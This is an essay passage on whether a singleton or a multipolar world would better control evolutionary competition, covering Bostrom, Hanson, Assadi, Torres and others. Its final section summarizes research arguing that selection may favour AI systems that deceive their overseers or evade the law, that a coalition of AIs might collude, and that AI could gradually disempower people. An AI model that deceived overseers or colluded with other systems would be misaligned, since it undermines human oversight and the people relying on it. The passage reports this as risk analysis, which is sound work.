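Bostrom did not weigh these drawbacks and benefits against each other, and it would be hard to do so in general because the balance depends on the type of singleton.

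### A world of many superintelligent powers

Bostrom discussed the alternative, a multipolar scenario in which no single agent takes over the world, in a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, part of the same online reading group as *Superintelligence 18*, he allowed that this could happen naturally or that people might arrange it for safety.

In this chapter, Bostrom returned to the 2004 essay's outsourced minds, the possibility that the most productive minds will not be conscious, and the warning that evolution need not mean progress. He mainly added an account of how ordinary people and digital workers would fare in the meantime. He assumed that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps too little for a human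 to live on. Capital, which includes the machines, would earn all the income. Its owners would become very rich, and a small part of their wealth could support everyone else through charity or taxes.

This wealth might not last if every new mind received a share of a common fund. Suppose 1,000 minds split an income of $1,000,000 equally, so each receives $1,000. If one of them copies itself, it and its copy together receive $1,998, while each of the others loses about a dollar. Every mind has the same incentive to copy itself, much as each of Alexander's fish farmers had a reason to disconnect his filter, so the population grows until everyone is poor. If parents have to support their copies from their own money, the mind and its copy get $500 each and nobody else loses anything. Bostrom accepted that such a rule could prevent the slide into poverty.

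In the reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, members argued about whether the rule would be enough. One proposed treating an original mind and all its copies as a single "citizen unit" with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income. Another objected that less efficient units would have to defend their property against more efficient ones, which might attack with weapons, hacking, propaganda or politics. The first answered that he was assuming a monopoly of power that enforced the law. His critic replied that any system becomes feasible on that assumption, and that asking where the monopoly comes from leads "back to a singleton".

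The critic added that most minds might be poor even if the system worked. Suppose ten units have equal wealth, nine of them contain one mind each, and the tenth divides into a thousand minds. More than 99% of all minds would live in the crowded unit, but the other nine units would own 90% of the wealth. Whether this is a failure depends on whether one cares about the typical mind or about how much of the world's resources support good lives. In 2004, Bostrom was concerned mainly with the resources.

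In the book, he also considered a future in which most biological humans live as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by technology they cannot afford. The reading group's host thought this unlikely, because people who owned some capital would do very well as long as nobody stole it or tricked them out of it and they didn't have too many children.

Digital workers might be much like slaves, and employers might select those who liked being slaves. Employers would often find it convenient to copy a worker for one job and then switch the copy off, which in a sense would kill a person. These objections to a competitive economy hold even if the minds in it stay conscious. They also apply to a singleton, which could use workers the same way, and no other employer would be bidding for them.

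The chapter's last part covers how a singleton might still form after a multipolar start. According to a reader's summary of the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), a second technological leap might give one superintelligent system a decisive advantage over the others. The powers might also unite by treaty. They could then avoid wars and arms races and share in colonizing space. These are the first two benefits on the 2005 list.

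These are good reasons for the powers to work together, but they do not show that a singleton would be better overall, because the dangers from the 2005 note still apply. One member of the reading group concluded from the chapter that multipolar outcomes could be extremely good or extremely bad. The same is true of singletons, so this does not favour either arrangement.

### Why Hanson expects a ban on leaving home

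*Superintelligence 17* describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. His dispute with those who expect a singleton is largely about whether one machine could suddenly outgrow all the others, and his longer-run forecast is close to Bostrom's. In his blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that human organizations have kept growing in size and scope since foraging bands, and that much stronger global governance is therefore likely within a few centuries. Bostrom had already based his own forecast on the same trend.

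Hanson adds that people want this. Few favour smaller governments, and even when a government keeps failing at a task, as with the war on drugs, people tend to give it more money and power. He finds futurists especially keen on global control. Some want it to manage capitalism or limit population, and others want it to stop evolution from eliminating consciousness or changing our descendants' values. He expects artificial life to speed up natural selection at about the time a strong world government exists. On this account, belief in the evolutionary argument for a singleton will help to bring one about, whether or not the argument is sound.

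Colonies around other stars would threaten everything such a government had achieved, because they could let their populations explode or their values drift, and then outcompete industries at home. The government could hardly supervise them, since messages would take years to arrive. Hanson had already written in 2008 that full control would require each colonist to work hard to prevent any wide variation in personality among neighbours and descendants, and even in their own future selves.

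A single failure would undo the policy. Suppose each settled star has a one in a million chance each year of producing a group that escapes control and expands freely. The chance of an escape within a thousand years is then about 0.1% with one star and about 63% with a thousand. Hanson therefore expects the authorities to be strongly tempted to ban colonization beyond some manageable distance. He speculates that if aliens are behind any UFOs, they must have enforced such a ban on themselves for millions of years.

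Hanson fears that a singleton would not settle space at all, a danger missing from Bostrom's 2005 list. Bostrom saw a singleton as a way to settle space without waste. A race to settle space that wasted 90% of the 760 million galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's count would still leave the equivalent of 76 million, while a civilization that stayed at home would have a small part of one. A permanent ban might therefore be a greater loss than the waste if the winners of the race led lives even slightly worth living, but if their lives had no value, one solar system of contented people would be better than all their galaxies.

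Hanson also notes that a civilization that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it met an expanding one. He thinks such a meeting is perhaps a billion years away and suspects that this will seem too distant to matter much.

His forecast may not hold for every kind of singleton. A machine that could send identical, reliable copies of itself to other stars would face less risk from colonies than a government of humans who disagree with one another. But it does apply to some of the gentler possibilities on Bostrom's list, such as a democratic world republic.

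### Selection under a world government

Hanson also doubts that a world government could guide selection for long. In *On Evolved Values* (December 2021), he described a prediction he finds disturbing. People now have a jumble of habits and desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, but he expects that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply know that they want more descendants. In a varied and changing world, a mind that understands this goal directly can work out how to achieve it better than one that relies on old habits.

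If a government decided who could reproduce, our descendants would still aim to reproduce, but they would have to do different things to succeed. Selection would favour those who gained influence over a strong democratic world government and won its favours, or those who pleased the autocrat if there were one.

This is a problem for Bostrom's proposal to tax minds without hobbies. Suppose the tax takes 5% of a lineage's income each year. If a lineage could win an exemption by spending 1% of its income on lobbying, it would keep an extra 4%, and lineages that were good at lobbying would spread. To prevent this, the singleton would have to make lobbying for an exemption cost more than the tax.

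Elections could make this harder still. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that many people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to have the right to reproduce, and no one to be able to buy an election. If a digital mind can cheaply copy itself, a society can't easily have all three, because anyone with enough money could create voters.

The tax might also preserve an activity without preserving the reason for it. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents do things like playing music for their own sake. A mind that wanted only descendants would also play music if musicians were allowed to make more copies of themselves, but it would stop when that subsidy ended.

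Hanson could see no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would require a strong government over the entire civilization, and it would work only until the civilization met expanding aliens. He thought it also risked decay, and wrote that it did not seem at all worth it.

Bostrom could reasonably object to the word "only", because he wanted to change what selection rewards, not halt it. In a note added to his post, Hanson conceded that there may be several equilibria, and that in one of them the behaviour that maximizes reproduction could also serve other values. This is close to what Bostrom's policy is meant to achieve. Hanson still questioned whether anyone could maintain the right conditions for long periods, and whether the equilibrium itself would drift.

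### Would a world government decay?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson grants that global governance can prevent wars between states, set common standards, widen trade and deal with problems like climate change. He repeats familiar worries about internal conflict and permanent totalitarian rule, then adds a separate worry about decay. Some systems keep renewing themselves, he says, while others gradually lose the ability to change.

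His clearest case is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its parts come to depend on each other in more ways, which makes further changes harder. Reorganizing the program helps for a while, but its owners almost always end up replacing it with one written from scratch. Legal codes also become tangled, and sometimes a ruler has them simplified, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson also points to the rise and fall of empires, and he later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found ancient states decayed over time.

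Open industries and whole biospheres, however, keep innovating even though the firms and organisms in them decline. Hanson asks which kind of system a world government would resemble. He does not claim to know, and wonders whether keeping it very simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

The examples are suggestive but mixed. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, yet in the research Hanson cites they are no more likely to die in a given year. When a firm dies, its rivals can take over its customers, but a world government would have no rivals to take over from it, so rot would be much more serious there.

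However, a government that had decayed badly enough would probably break up, and the pieces would start competing again. Decay would therefore be most dangerous in a government that lost its other abilities but could still suppress rivals. Hanson's fear of decay is thus partly at odds with Bostrom's fear of a permanently stable bad singleton. A regime can be both stagnant and secure, but fallen empires are not evidence that a stagnant regime would be secure.

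One of Hanson's readers suggested a government that responds to planet-wide threats and guarantees human rights but leaves nearly everything else to smaller units. Such a government might prevent much of the rot, but it would be too weak to control evolution unless it treated uncontrolled reproduction as one of those threats.

### Too little selection among cultures

Since 2024, Hanson has argued that the world already has too little of one kind of competition, a problem he calls cultural drift. He presented it that year in a talk at Manifest, a forecasting conference, and in an essay for the magazine *Quillette*, which he discussed on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). A later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, is subtitled "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

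According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of the talk, Hanson starts from the idea that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and he holds that the same is true of cultures. A company can try out a new product by itself, but one couple can hardly change the age at which everyone in their society expects to marry. Customs like that improve mainly when whole societies with different customs do better or worse than each other.

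Hanson thinks this process has nearly stopped. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die out because of peace, health and wealth. Meanwhile the environment changes quickly, and people admire activists who push for big changes that have little to do with a culture's survival. Selection now works mainly through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

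If there is only one culture, selection has no differences in growth rate to act on, so nothing stops a harmful custom from spreading to everyone. Low fertility shows how serious this could be. If women everywhere averaged 1.5 children, when replacing the population required 2.1, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. Eight billion people would become one million after about 27 generations, or roughly 800 years. In practice, groups with large families, like the Hutterites, would probably take over long before that.

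Bostrom thought shared values could form a singleton, and the world culture Hanson describes somewhat resembles one of that kind. It is not a singleton yet, because it can't prevent groups like the Hutterites from growing. But it shows how people could approach one without planning to, and without checking that their shared values are good or can last.

Bostrom feared too much selection and Hanson fears too little, but both could be right about different periods. Hanson is concerned with the harm cultures may do to themselves before selection has had time to catch up with modern conditions, and Bostrom was concerned with what selection would remove after that.

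Cultural drift also makes a singleton's task harder. A government that ended competition would still have to notice when its customs were becoming harmful, and it would have no other society to compare itself with.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson wrote that he had long worried that a world government might rot, destroy civilization or prevent colonization. The danger had not seemed urgent because he thought existing forms of government were too incompetent to run a world for long. He began to worry more about futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. A futarchy might be competent enough to last. If its goals were to preserve itself and keep residents happy, it could suppress rivals while cultural drift took humanity "comfortably toward extinction".

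In the same post, Hanson wrote that a large regional futarchy, committed to a long-term sacred goal that rules out collapse, might be what it takes to reach the stars. So he does not oppose all large-scale coordination. His view here is close to Bostrom's, since both think the outcome of a competent world government depends on its goals. Hanson still prefers a regional futarchy to a global one. If a regional futarchy chose badly, people outside it could carry on.

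### Facts, values and disowned descendants

Much of the disagreement is factual. Most of Hanson's stated objections would lose their force if someone could show that a world government would settle space, renew itself and resist capture by the people it regulated, while showing that conscious minds with friendships and hobbies would thrive under unlimited competition would largely remove Bostrom's fourth benefit. Nobody can test either claim, and both men rely on history from before any minds could copy themselves.

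Bostrom and Hanson might still disagree if they knew all the facts, because they respond differently to descendants who are unlike us. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander contrasted Bostrom's alarm at brutal competition among digital minds with Hanson's more tolerant view of it. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compared people who reject such a future to parents who disown a child. He wrote that foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers often despised those of industrial society. He argued that before disowning our descendants, we should find out what they enjoy and take pride in, and listen to what they dislike about us. If people still wanted to disown them after that, he could not confidently call it wrong.

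The comparison between farmers and foragers works better for hard-working uploads than for the unconscious economy in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. A farmer could tell a forager what was good about farming, but an economy without conscious beings has no point of view to consider. The advice to look closely before judging is still useful, because it would matter a great deal whether the economy really had no conscious beings in it.

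Hanson also denies that the present generation's values give it a special right to wait until everything is settled. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (October 2021), he criticized a proposal that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then put off irreversible changes for a very long time, until people reach a strong consensus about what to do. He quotes a writer more sympathetic to the proposal, who suggests that safety might need only a bare minimum of binding international rules, because a world government could lead to global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values.

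In an online discussion of that post, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a commenter argued that the dispute was simply about values. The commenter said that Hanson does not want the future to go well by anything like present human standards, and that the upload economy in *The Age of Em* would contain very little of what people value. A reply, apparently from Hanson, denied this, saying that he had values and that the economy contained a great deal of what he valued, probably more than the world does today.

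If the reply is sincere, the commenter's diagnosis is too simple. Hanson does judge the future by standards he holds now, and Bostrom would recognize some of them, such as wanting minds to have lives they consider worth living. They may differ over how much weight to give the quality of each life and how much to give the number of lives. Suppose a thousand uploads each have a tenth of what a person today values in life. Someone who adds up value across minds would count them as equal to a hundred people living as we do, and so prefer them to ten such people. Someone who thinks a life without most art, play and friendship has lost nearly all its worth might prefer the ten people.

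This difference affects how big a risk each would take with a singleton. As with Alexander's Gardener, the more value someone expects competition to leave, the more likely a singleton must be to turn out well before it is worth the risk. Hanson could therefore accept Bostrom's whole account of how selection works and still reasonably reject a singleton.

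## Other ways to stop competitive selection

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three conditions that might keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a lasting world government and can stretch to cover strong coordination. It does not cover independent powers that can each defend themselves, so a defensive advantage is the most direct challenge to the claim that only a singleton could control evolution.

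### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he guessed that the inhabitants of such a future would probably find it reasonable, since many arrangements work better when the people involved want them. Their approval would not show that anyone had chosen it. A compromise that leaves everyone a little unhappy still counts as chosen if the leading powers could have reached it by bargaining.

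His main example is the spread of farming to the detriment of foragers. He admitted in the interview that there are no memoirs by people who regretted becoming farmers. But even if foragers would have welcomed the change, they could not have decided on it together, because nobody in the Stone Age could coordinate across continents.

On Hear This Idea, Assadi also made clearer than the paper does that he was mainly interested in whether people can choose the future, and less in whether the outcome is one they would have picked. He left aside whether anyone could know enough to choose well, since that would require understanding what an action now will mean in millions of years. His three conditions therefore make choice possible but don't guarantee that anyone chooses well.

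### A government over everyone

Assadi adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence. A world government could use its monopoly to ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to outcomes people do not want. In a race to settle space, for instance, it could decide how much each settler may take and confiscate the holdings of anyone who took more.

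Such a government could grow out of existing international bodies if they gained the power to use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can now do little more than withhold help with civilian nuclear power from states it believes are building weapons. A new religion or ideology might also unite the world. Assadi points out that someone in the year 600 who wondered which state would rule the Middle East would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

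A world government could also come from conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15% to, say, 95%. That country would have to outgrow the rest of the world by a larger factor than Britain did, since the same factor would raise its share to only about 76%.

Even that much wealth might not be enough to conquer a well-defended rival. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul make an invasion unattractive.

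### Agreements without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that only a state could stop people from ruining a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing private property. The economist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had protected shared resources without a state. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots, and everyone moved one spot each day. No outside authority had to police this, because anyone who fished in the wrong spot got in another fisher's way.

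Alexander's fish farmers would find this system harder to copy. One farmer without a filter costs each of the others only a dollar a month, so nobody has much reason to confront him, whereas a cheat in Alanya ruins one particular person's day of fishing. Secretly creating a mind that cares only about growth would be more like switching off a filter, because the harm would fall on everyone and might take centuries to become noticeable.

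Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why even rational powers can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. They may not know each other's strength, and they may be unable to commit to keeping their promises. Technology could help with both. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders show that they are sincere. Cryptography might let a state prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing anything that would help an enemy destroy its weapons.

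The parties to a treaty could make their promises more binding by depositing money that they would lose if they were caught cheating. This should work when cheating brings a limited gain. If a violation is worth $10 billion and has a 50% chance of detection, a deposit of more than $20 billion makes the expected loss larger than the gain. But a power that could outgrow all the others by cheating might eventually gain the whole world, and no deposit could match that.

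The parties might instead build robots together to enforce the treaty, if they could trust each other's engineering. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because systems built like today's may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

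Agreement would also be easier if people's goals grew more alike. More reliable social science might settle political disputes that are really about facts, and moral views might converge after enough reflection. If goals converged far enough, they would produce the singleton of shared values that Bostrom described. A treaty strong enough to withstand every challenge and direct the whole world's development would probably be a singleton too. The fishers of Alanya were not a singleton, since they controlled only one fishery and the Turkish state could have overruled them.

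### Neighbours that can be ignored

Strong defence can stop competitive selection without an agreement between the competitors. Farmers displaced foragers across the continents, but before long-distance sailing they could not reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Assadi suggests that the islanders could keep their way of life because the sea protected them, even though they would probably have lost a fight over land.

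Future technology might protect whole states in the same way. If attackers could not take a society's territory, it could support music and idle minds even if this slowed its growth. Its rivals might become a thousand times richer and still be unable to displace it. Slower growth would then no longer lead to displacement, as Bostrom's argument assumes it does.

If the defended societies had no contact, each would be a singleton in its own domain, because Bostrom allowed for many singletons too far apart to affect one another. The counterexample is therefore a group of states that can reach but not conquer each other. No agency stands above them, yet each can control evolution within its own borders.

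Each state would still need a government strong enough to stop selection at home, and that government could turn out badly, but the risk would be spread across several states. If ten secure states each had an independent 50% chance of protecting what people value, the chance that all of them would fail would be about one in a thousand, compared with one in two for a singleton with the same odds.

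Security at home does not determine who gets unclaimed territory. In Hear This Idea, Assadi imagined rules under which whoever first reaches a star keeps it forever and nobody may use violence. Selection could still favour the settlers most obsessed with grabbing stars. He accepted that Shulman's strategy might answer this, since people with other goals could grab stars just as eagerly and enjoy them later, but he was not sure that people would be willing to wait.

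The source of a territory's security also matters. One of Assadi's examples is a world in which every state has an antimatter bomb that could destroy everything, so nobody dares to attack. He mentioned the researcher Lukas Finnveden's objection that it is odd to call such a bomb defensive. These bombs would also be very dangerous over the periods that matter here. If ten states each had a one in a thousand chance per year of setting off their bomb by accident, the chance of avoiding an accident for a thousand years would be less than one in 20,000.

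Nobody knows whether future weapons will favour defence. In space, defenders might see an attacker from far away, but a fairly small projectile at high speed could do enormous damage to a planet, and it could come from any direction. Assadi had no firm view on which would matter more. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe will protect everyone from distant rivals, because groups of galaxies will lose contact with each other within tens of billions of years, but it will not protect anyone from competitors inside the same group.

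### Multiplying the chances

Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the chance that there is no world government, multiplied by the chance that strong coordination fails without one, and then by the chance that defence is too weak if both are missing. For example, if each condition has a 30% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that none holds is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

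| Chance of each condition, given that the earlier ones fail | Chance that none holds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 0.8% |

Asked for his own estimate on Hear This Idea, Assadi put the bound at roughly one tenth, which would follow if each condition had about a 54% chance. He cared less about the number than about showing how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility. The result has to be lower if extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI might come first. A 10% chance that one or the other does would reduce 34% to about 31%.

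The three probabilities are easy to misjudge because they depend on each other. If nobody has managed to conquer the world, one likely reason is that defence is strong. A defensive advantage is therefore more likely in a world without a world government than in general.

The bound also depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing. This is very plausible if the question is whether anyone could choose the future, because it is hard to see how they could without these conditions. It is less certain if the question is whether people would have rejected the outcome, because competition might happen to favour much of what they value, as Alexander's critics argue it often has.

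Relaxing the premise does not necessarily lower the overall probability, because a remedy can exist and still fail. A world government might be incompetent, or its officials might compete in harmful ways. If an evolutionary future has an 80% chance when none of the conditions hold and a 20% chance when at least one does, the overall probability is about 41% with the 30% figures.

### Whether to prevent an evolutionary future

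An evolutionary future would not necessarily be bad. In Hear This Idea, Assadi suggested looking at the history of life, which competition shaped without any plan. People who think that history has contained more happiness than suffering have some reason to be optimistic. So do people who think well-being consists in getting what one wants, since evolution tends to produce creatures whose surroundings can often satisfy their wants. He guessed that such a future would probably be "better than nothing" and that people should try to improve on it if they could do so without extreme risks.

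It could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one, and Assadi sees no reason to expect competition to favor what is best.

Some ways of stopping competitive selection carry their own serious risks. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned, much as Bostrom did, that a world tyranny could be very stable because it would have no outside rivals. Caplan argued that its rulers could even benefit from stagnation, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime.

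Assadi thinks it may be better to promote coordination between states than world government, and he said in the interview that coordination would also reduce the risk of war. Better lie detectors or deposits for treaties would be useful even to people who think selection will never be a problem. Coordination also doesn't require anyone to give up control to an authority that might turn bad, although a treaty strong enough to stop selection everywhere would bring back much of that danger.

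### Governing across light-years

All three remedies become harder to assess once people settle other stars. Assadi told Hear This Idea that a government on Earth would also have to police space, and that he had little idea how it could do so. In his paper, he sets aside another of Finnveden's points, that the problem returns each time civilizations from different planets meet.

In a note to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom suggested that a singleton could build its colonizers to obey its basic law wherever they went, and delay expansion until it could do this reliably. Their distance from Earth would then matter less. Assadi gives some reasons to think that artificial systems could preserve their goals this well. They can correct copying errors, they need not die and leave power to successors with other views, and somebody could reset them to an earlier state if they drifted.

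The proposal's reliance on somebody to reset colonies is a weak point, because a colony that has changed its goals may not want to be reset. Every new colony also gives a group another chance to escape, which is the problem that leads Hanson to expect a ban on settlement.

But a single escape need not be fatal if settled systems are easy to defend. A lawless colony could spread quickly to empty stars around it, but not to those that loyal colonies already held. Bostrom's proposal would therefore be most fragile early in the expansion, when the most territory is still unclaimed.

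Phil Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that a colonized universe would be ungovernable. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages and religions. They would find each other's intentions harder to understand, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each would arm itself as a precaution, and its neighbours would see a threat and arm themselves too. Within a country, a government can stop this spiral by protecting people from one another, but Torres thought distance would prevent any cosmic government from doing so.

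One of Torres's examples is Gliese 581 d, 20.4 light-years from Earth, which the article counts among the nearer planets that people might settle. If a war broke out there, news would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a police force travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 82 years to get there.

Torres did not expect threats of retaliation to keep the peace either. With billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked it. Weapons have also often developed faster than defences. A species that merely feared an attack would then have a reason to strike first.

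*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* disputes nearly every step of Torres's argument. It was written as a reply for the journal *Futures*, where Torres had made the argument at greater length. It argues that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial. Delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, and people with much longer lives would find them easier to bear. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres feared.

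The reply also argues that attackers would be at a huge disadvantage. They would have to carry everything across interstellar space, while defenders could watch them approach and concentrate their forces. As Sandberg also assumed, a desperate defender could destroy whatever the attackers had come for, apart from the star itself. Plunder would also have little point while billions of undefended stars were available. Torres had mentioned weapons in the journal that could destroy a galaxy, but pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take more energy than completely converting the matter of 3,000 suns into energy would release.

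These points about logistics are the strongest part of the reply, although they rest on guesses about weapons that nobody has built. The reply also claims that future minds will have lost the motives for aggression, since those motives come from natural selection among living bodies and minds that can copy themselves at will would no longer have them. This claim is much weaker, because easy copying could make selection faster, as Bostrom and Hanson both expected.

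Elsewhere, the reply itself relies on selection. To argue that absurd goals would be rare in the universe, it compares a machine that wants only paper clips with one that wants only spaceships. The spaceship builder would easily win a conflict and spread its own values through the universe. That is a good reason not to fear a universe full of paper clips, but a universe devoted to building spaceships is close to the outcome that worried Bostrom.

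If Torres is right about distance, a singleton could not control settlers by sending orders and police after them. It would have to act before they left, either by building obedience into them or by keeping them at home. If the reply is right about defence, a singleton would be less necessary, because communities that want art and leisure could survive among hostile neighbours. It would also be less able to restrain settlers once they had spread out, because the same defensive advantage would protect a colony devoted entirely to growth.

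The reply also objects to banning space settlement to prevent variety, because minds and cultures will become more varied on Earth too, so anyone who wanted to prevent variety would have to suppress it everywhere. A footnote extends this objection to Bostrom's singleton, suggesting that all realistic singletons might be morally repugnant for the same reason. This goes too far as an objection to Bostrom, who allowed for a singleton that contains many independent ways of life. It applies better to a government that tries to stop unwanted kinds of mind from arising.

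### Two restatements about AI

More recent writers have applied the argument to AI systems that compete for work and influence. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies would adopt whichever systems helped them most against their rivals. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better and spread. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, less altruistic ones could outcompete them.

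Hendrycks considered giving AI systems better goals and adding an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions. He thought both would help but not be enough, partly because selection might favour systems that deceive their overseers or themselves. Well-meaning systems could also produce bad results together, much as people who each want a house or a profitable loan can cause a financial crisis.

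He therefore proposed an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that band together, with human help, against any that try to dominate. He took the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans restrained bullies this way. The Leviathan works only while no single system is stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks warned that the group itself might collude or concentrate power. In Assadi's terms, the Leviathan is strong coordination. If it could defeat every challenger and set the rules for everyone, it would also be a singleton, even if it had no single ruler.

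In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that even a successful Leviathan might not remove. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of output pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and bargaining power, and businesses would have less reason to supply what people want. People might still be comfortable while their share of influence shrank, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that machines could use more profitably.

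Governments could try to prevent this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to come under the same pressure. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has little incentive to represent its citizens. A world government funded the same way would also have little incentive to do so, and could end all rivalry between states while still neglecting the people it ruled. Preventing competition would therefore not be enough unless people also kept some power over the government.

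Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They call for ways to measure how much influence people are losing, efforts to protect that influence, and research on how large numbers of interacting agents behave. Like Hendrycks, they think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not solve the problem.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stopped while businesses and states still needed human workers, people would probably keep much of their influence. Assadi, by contrast, is concerned about a slowdown in technology because he expects it to give selection more time to work.
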